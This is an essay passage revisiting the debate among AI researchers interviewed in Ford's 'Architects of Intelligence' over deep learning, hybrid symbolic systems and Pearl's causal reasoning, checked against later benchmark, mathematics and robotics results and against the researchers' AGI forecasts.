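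Ford relayed Hinton's dismissal of hybrids and added an argument on Hinton's behalf. He suggested that the brain evolved over a very long time from something much closer to a blank slate, so any structure that intelligence needs might also emerge naturally in a neural network. On this view, training a network corresponds to the evolution of a species, so the fact that babies learn differently is not an objection.

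Tenenbaum called this "a reasonable thing to say" but didn't think evolution worked that way either. Deep learning usually fixes a network's layout and then adjusts its weights in small steps, while evolution changes the layout itself. Evolution searches among genetic programs for growing a body and a brain, and produces machines with very different structures. He preferred to think of both evolution and children's learning as searches through possible programs. Through culture, each generation also inherits ways of thinking, such as mathematics, that no individual could have invented alone.

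Ford had asked Marcus a similar question, whether an evolutionary algorithm could generate the innate structure automatically. Marcus doubted that this would be fast enough. Natural evolution took trillions of organisms and billions of years, and it sped up only once there were sets of genes that could be reused, as programmers reuse old code. He thought researchers who tried to evolve networks one connection at a time were starting from too early a stage.

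Both answers show that deep learning is a poor copy of evolution, but that doesn't mean it will fail. As Hinton had pointed out, backpropagation is much faster than evolution. It might reach the same abilities by a different route if the layout chosen by the network's designers is flexible enough. Tenenbaum came close to granting this. He said that big companies had made neural networks very powerful by building hardware and software to suit them, and that it made sense for those companies to see how far the approach would go. He claimed only that the way human children develop is the one path to intelligence that we know works.

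### Pearl: seeing, intervening and imagining

Pearl's objection was about what any person or machine can learn from data. In the 1980s he had developed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable passes messages about probabilities to its neighbors. People found these networks much easier to build when the arrows ran from causes to effects, for example from a disease to its symptoms. Pearl wondered why, since the mathematics of probability didn't require that direction. He concluded that statistics had no way to write down even a simple causal statement such as "mud does not cause rain". He spent the next 30 years developing a language for such statements, building on diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright had drawn in the 1920s.

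Pearl told Ford that deep learning was "curve fitting", which he meant as a description rather than an insult. Given a cloud of points, a network finds a very intricate function that passes close to them. Pearl agreed that this had done amazing things, which he attributed to a surprising number of easy problems. But he distinguished three levels of thinking, seeing, intervening and imagining, and said that a machine that only fits curves stays at the level of seeing.

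A small example shows what he meant. Suppose that X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and that someone records 1,000 cases:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 400 | 100 |
| X = 0 | 100 | 400 |

X and Y are each 1 half the time, and they agree in 80 percent of cases. Seeing means predicting one from the other. If X is 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, and a network could learn this easily.

Two causal explanations fit the table. In one, X causes Y, so a coin toss determines X and Y then matches it with probability 0.8. In the other, Y causes X, so the coin toss determines Y and X then matches it with probability 0.8. Both produce the table exactly, so even a million more cases would not help to choose between them.

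The difference appears when somebody intervenes and forces X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X has no effect on Y, which will still be 1 with probability 0.5. Pearl's example was malaria. People who blamed it on bad air would take a breathing mask to the swamp, while people who blame mosquitoes take a net.

Imagining means asking what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Suppose X causes Y, and in one case both were 0. Whether Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 depends on how X causes Y. If Y copies X 80 percent of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise, then Y must have been copying X in this case, so it would certainly have been 1. But Y might instead copy X 60 percent of the time, and be stuck at 1 for 20 percent and at 0 for the other 20 percent. Both mechanisms give the same results in every experiment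 that sets X. Under the second, though, Y could have been either copying X or stuck at 0, so the probability that it would have been 1 is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. To answer the question, a machine needs a model of the mechanism as well as the results of experiments. Pearl thought people use this kind of imagining to invent things, feel regret and hold each other responsible.

He told Ford that these were theoretical limits and not a matter of opinion. He was right about the table above, but the limit applies only to someone who observes without intervening and makes no assumptions. Setting X to 1 in one hundred trials would probably settle the direction of causation, since we would expect Y = 1 in about 80 of them under one story and about 50 under the other.

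Assumptions can help establish what causes what, even without an experiment. If X always happens before Y, for example, Y can't cause X. With three variables, the pattern of correlations may be enough to work out the direction of cause. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two tossed coins lands heads. Each coin will be correlated with the bell, but the coins won't be correlated with each other. They normally would be if the bell controlled them. Anyone willing to assume that there are no hidden causes and no effects that happen to cancel out can infer that the coins affect the bell. This is consistent with Pearl's point that causal conclusions need causal assumptions.

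The limits apply to every kind of learner, including people, and not just to neural networks. A network that learns from experiments, or from books in which people have written down what causes what, has more information than a table of correlations provides. Pearl said that someone might get a ready-made causal model from parents or culture, but would still need the mental machinery to use it. He thought children and scientists discover causes by "playful manipulation", and that they need some kind of built-in template for storing what they find.

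Ford asked whether DeepMind's reinforcement learning might discover causes that way. Pearl said it could help, but only with actions the system had already seen. He pointed out that nobody had ever banned cigarettes, yet people can think through what would happen if a government did. His objection is strong against a system that learns a separate score for each action, but weaker against one that builds a general model from its experience and uses it to work out the effects of new actions, as Bengio and LeCun hoped networks would learn to do. Pearl expected neural networks and reinforcement learning to be "essential components" of an intelligent machine, provided they worked within a causal model.

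## Ford's own view and the evidence since the interviews

Ford didn't take a side. In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* he called AI "a wide open field" and said the coming innovations, their pace and their uses were all deeply uncertain. He credited deep learning with powering the AI revolution, but added "at least so far". When he talked to Etzioni, he said he thought Cyc, a decades-long project to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules, had become "kind of unwieldy". He also suggested that a machine would come close to true intelligence if it could learn something from a textbook chapter and then use it in a real situation.

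Ford returned to the subject in *Rule of the Robots* (2021), after three more years of rapid progress. IEEE Spectrum described the book as balanced and generally optimistic about AI's effect on society. That optimism is compatible with expecting either neural networks or hybrids to win.

In 2018 it was reasonable to be undecided, because neither side could point to a machine with common sense or a general ability to reason. Companies have since built systems that test several of the claims Ford heard.

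### Does common sense come from training?

Ford told Etzioni that some researchers expected common sense to "emerge organically" from enough data and better learning methods. Etzioni said he had seen no data to support this and would be very excited if any appeared. He called neural networks "high-capacity statistical models" that keep improving with more data but only multiply and add tables of numbers. People who thought such models were on a clear path to general intelligence reminded him of a child who climbs a tree, points at the moon and says he is on his way there.

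Etzioni's point about multiplying and adding is weak. He also told Ford that the brain is only atoms and that thought is a form of computation, so he could hardly object to intelligence arising from simple operations. His test results were better evidence. The Allen Institute had built a program called Aristo to take school science exams, and it had beaten every entry from several thousand teams in a public competition, but it still got about a D on a full test.

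Aristo could represent a concept such as photosynthesis at a sixth-grade level, but it struggled to apply it. Etzioni's example was a question about whether the leaves of a plant in a dark room will grow faster, slower or at the same rate if someone moves it nearer the window. A student has to realize that windows let in light, which the question doesn't mention. Machines also struggled to say whether an elephant would fit through a doorway. Etzioni used the term "AI paradox" to describe how such questions were hard for machines even though championship Go was easy for them.

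His institute responded with Project Mosaic, a $125 million effort to give computers common sense. The researchers planned to write a test of common sense first and then measure every program against it, which the builders of Cyc had not been able to do in 35 years. They hoped to gather the knowledge by crowdsourcing and machine learning. When Ford asked him about the project, Bengio said common sense would not come from somebody sticking "little bits of knowledge into your head".

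Aristo's own results soon supported Bengio's view. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that it correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. Much of the improvement came from neural language models trained on large amounts of text.

By 2026, researchers had to search for simple questions that the leading models got wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions on tasks such as counting objects, following instructions and keeping track of positions. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each, making 136 groups of four. The best five of the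 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right.

The models did worse when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time. Each model tried each question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the probability that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

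where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model with five correct answers out of six therefore scores 5/15, or 33 percent, on that question, although it was right 83 percent of the time. Multiplying the scores for the four questions gives the score for the group. On this measure the five best models averaged 86 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

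This standard is strict. If mistakes were random, someone who was right 91 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about once in five attempts. People's mistakes probably aren't that random, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to answer the same question four times, so nobody knows how people would score by it.

The models seem to have the relevant abilities but not to use them reliably. If the failures came from a missing concept, as a critic could still argue, a model that failed one question should usually fail its close variants too. Instead, when one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This unreliability matters a good deal if the models are to work unsupervised.

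The kinds of mistakes the models made would have surprised most of the people Ford interviewed. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. The models averaged 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following but 83 percent on vision. People did better on vision (84 percent) than on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent). They answered a larger set of questions, so their scores can't be compared directly with the models', only the order of the two skills. Hinton had told Ford that networks would beat people at interpreting medical images but remain much worse at reasoning about them. Interpreting medical images is a narrower task than interpreting everyday photographs, but on these tests the models did better at reasoning than at vision.

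Kelly and colleagues found some of the behavior Marcus had complained about in 2018, but it explains few of the errors models still make. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an important detail changed.

Etzioni now has the data he asked for. Language models learned a great deal of everyday knowledge in training, without anything like Cyc's library of rules. But they learned most of it from people's writing, so their success is weaker evidence about whether a machine could get common sense by watching the world, as LeCun hoped.

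### Can a network learn about causes?

Pearl's limits apply to a learner that only observes. Language models only predict text in their initial training, but that text is full of results from experiments people have run. It is harder to tell whether a network can work out effects that nobody has written about. A model's training text may include the claim that smoking causes cancer many thousands of times, so its answer to a question about smoking is weak evidence of its ability to reason. Better tests use invented causes, or familiar situations with one crucial change.

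*Humanity's First Exam* includes only eight causal and counterfactual questions, in two groups. They belong to a reasoning and language category of 18 groups, on which the best models scored 89 percent for consistency, with an uncertainty range of 72 to 100 percent. These results rule out a general inability to reason in words, but they can't settle whether models reason well about causes.

A mathematical result makes the choice between networks and causal models look less stark. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A bet on the earlier example with X and Y shows why. Suppose someone is about to force X to 1, and the agent can pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Y is then 1. If X causes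 Y, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8, so the ticket is worth 80 cents and the agent should buy it. If Y causes X, the ticket is worth only 50 cents and the agent should refuse it.

An observer who knows that the agent bets well can therefore tell from its choice which variable is the cause. The observer can also change the price to find the probability at which the agent switches from buying to refusing. With enough bets and enough kinds of change, the observer could reconstruct all the causal relations that matter to the agent's success, so the information must be somewhere in the agent. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model.

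Pearl was right, then, that a machine needs a causal model to cope with unfamiliar changes. The theorem doesn't require programmers to write the model or build a special place for it. A network could hold it in its weights, as Bengio and LeCun hoped. The theorem also doesn't show that any existing network has such a model, because it applies only to agents that already make good decisions under many changes, and a system that gives the old answer to an altered riddle doesn't yet do that.

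### Are today's systems still deep learning?

Many chatbots can now write a computer program, send it to an interpreter, which runs it by following explicit rules, and read the result. Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that this settled his long dispute with Hinton. "Neurosymbolic" is his word for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation. Marcus noted that Hinton had told an audience in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". He also quoted the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who said that a language model with a code interpreter was obviously neurosymbolic.

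One of Marcus's best examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of rings on one of three pegs. The player moves one ring at a time and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. To move n rings, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest ring, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves T(n) is therefore

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

so three rings take 7 moves and eight rings take 255. Apple researchers had language models solve the puzzle without writing code, and the models broke down at eight rings. Marcus noted that another group got much better results by letting models write a program.

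The comparison is weaker evidence than he suggested. The network wrote a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of rings, and such a program expresses the kind of general rule that Marcus said networks couldn't learn. Carrying out 255 moves without a mistake is a different skill, and many people who understand the puzzle would want pencil and paper to do it.

A robot experiment supports him more directly. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports that Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared learned robot controllers with a hybrid system that joined neural networks to a symbolic planner. On a three-block version of the puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best learned controller 34 percent. On a four-block version, which was new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78 percent of the time and the learned controllers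 never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus acknowledged that the researchers had built it for one purpose, and that he would like a general system that could work out for itself what each task needs.

Duggan's team chose a planner suited to the task, whereas a code interpreter contains no knowledge about towers of rings or anything else outside programming. The network determines when to use it, what code to write and how to interpret the answer. Hinton had mocked a design in which a network was a "low-level servant" to symbolic reasoning, but in a chatbot the network directs the symbolic program.

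Marcus would answer that companies built this ability into their systems instead of letting the networks learn it. He also thought that models that work through a problem in several steps borrow from symbolic AI, and that companies use symbolic rules to generate some of the training data. Others remain opposed to hybrids. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is known for arguing that general methods eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Scientific American reported that he thought adding a symbolic element was "probably a mistake". LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

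Tests without tools help to separate these claims. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no search engine or code interpreter, and some of their questions required manipulating symbols strictly by rule, regardless of their meaning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following combined, even on the measure that required 16 correct answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a network needs separate machinery for symbols, at least for short problems.

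But the models needed to work through the problems before answering. When the researchers reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned, its score in this category fell from 98 to 55 percent, while its vision score fell only from 70 to 67. Bengio had told Ford that classical AI was right to study how people combine information step by step, and that he wanted neural networks to do the same. These models do so by generating intermediate text. Marcus can fairly call that an old symbolic idea, though no programmer wrote the rules the models follow.

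Mathematics is harder to classify. The papers in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* came from an unreleased model in October 2026. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had tried. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had mostly given the model a single prompt per problem.

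A complete proof in Lean accompanied 42 percent of the results. Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as code, and a checker accepts them only if every step follows from the rules. It is about as purely symbolic as software gets. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI hadn't explained how the model used Lean. If the model wrote a whole proof and Lean checked it at the end, the network did the reasoning. If Lean repeatedly rejected bad steps while the model was working, the checker was part of the search, much as the tree of moves was in AlphaGo. Marcus thought the system might be a real step toward AGI or might just make clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to check.

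In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credited much of it to Alpöge's guidance over several months. He also stressed the role of Lean and its library, mathlib, which has more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or even thousands of people over many years.

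Mathlib is a good example for the critics, because it is a working version of the explicit store of knowledge that Cyc's builders wanted. However, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The models had produced roughly eight times as much formal mathematics as Mathlib contained.

Marcus compared the achievement to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general language model. Marcus's stronger point is that mathematicians can check a proof mechanically, but nobody can check a diagnosis or a business plan that way. He had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on such checks would help mathematics more than other fields. This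 limits how far the success will spread, whether the system is a pure neural network or a hybrid.

### The forecasts

At the end of each conversation about AGI, Ford asked for the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of achieving it. Five people declined to answer. Bengio told him it was "useless to guess a date", though he was willing to say that it wouldn't happen in the next few years. The other 18 gave these answers, most of them anonymously:

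| Years from 2018 | Dates given | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040 | 4 |
| 50 to 80 | 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two people) | 7 |
| 100 or more | 2118 (three people), 2168 (two people), 2188, 2200 | 7 |

The mean date was 2099 and the median was 2093. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gave the earliest date, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest. Nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068. Many people were probably picking a round number to mean "not for a long time", since ten of the 18 answers were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away. Ford noted that most other surveys, with more participants, had produced dates between 2040 and 2050.

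None of the forecast dates has passed, and a single outcome can't disprove a forecast of a 50 percent chance. But people who expected AGI in a hundred years presumably didn't expect machines to be solving hundreds of open mathematical problems within eight years. Even Hinton, who had more faith in neural networks than almost anyone, told Ford it would be "quite a long time" before they reasoned as well as people, and in mathematics he was wrong.

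Etzioni named several "canaries in the coal mine" for Ford, achievements that would show AGI was getting closer. These are easier to check than a predicted date. One was a single program that could handle very different tasks, such as language, vision, board games and crossing a street. Current models handle language and images together, but the Tufts results suggest that learned robot controllers still have trouble with short physical tasks. Another sign was learning to recognize a new object from one example, in any lighting and even when it is partly hidden. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 16 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.
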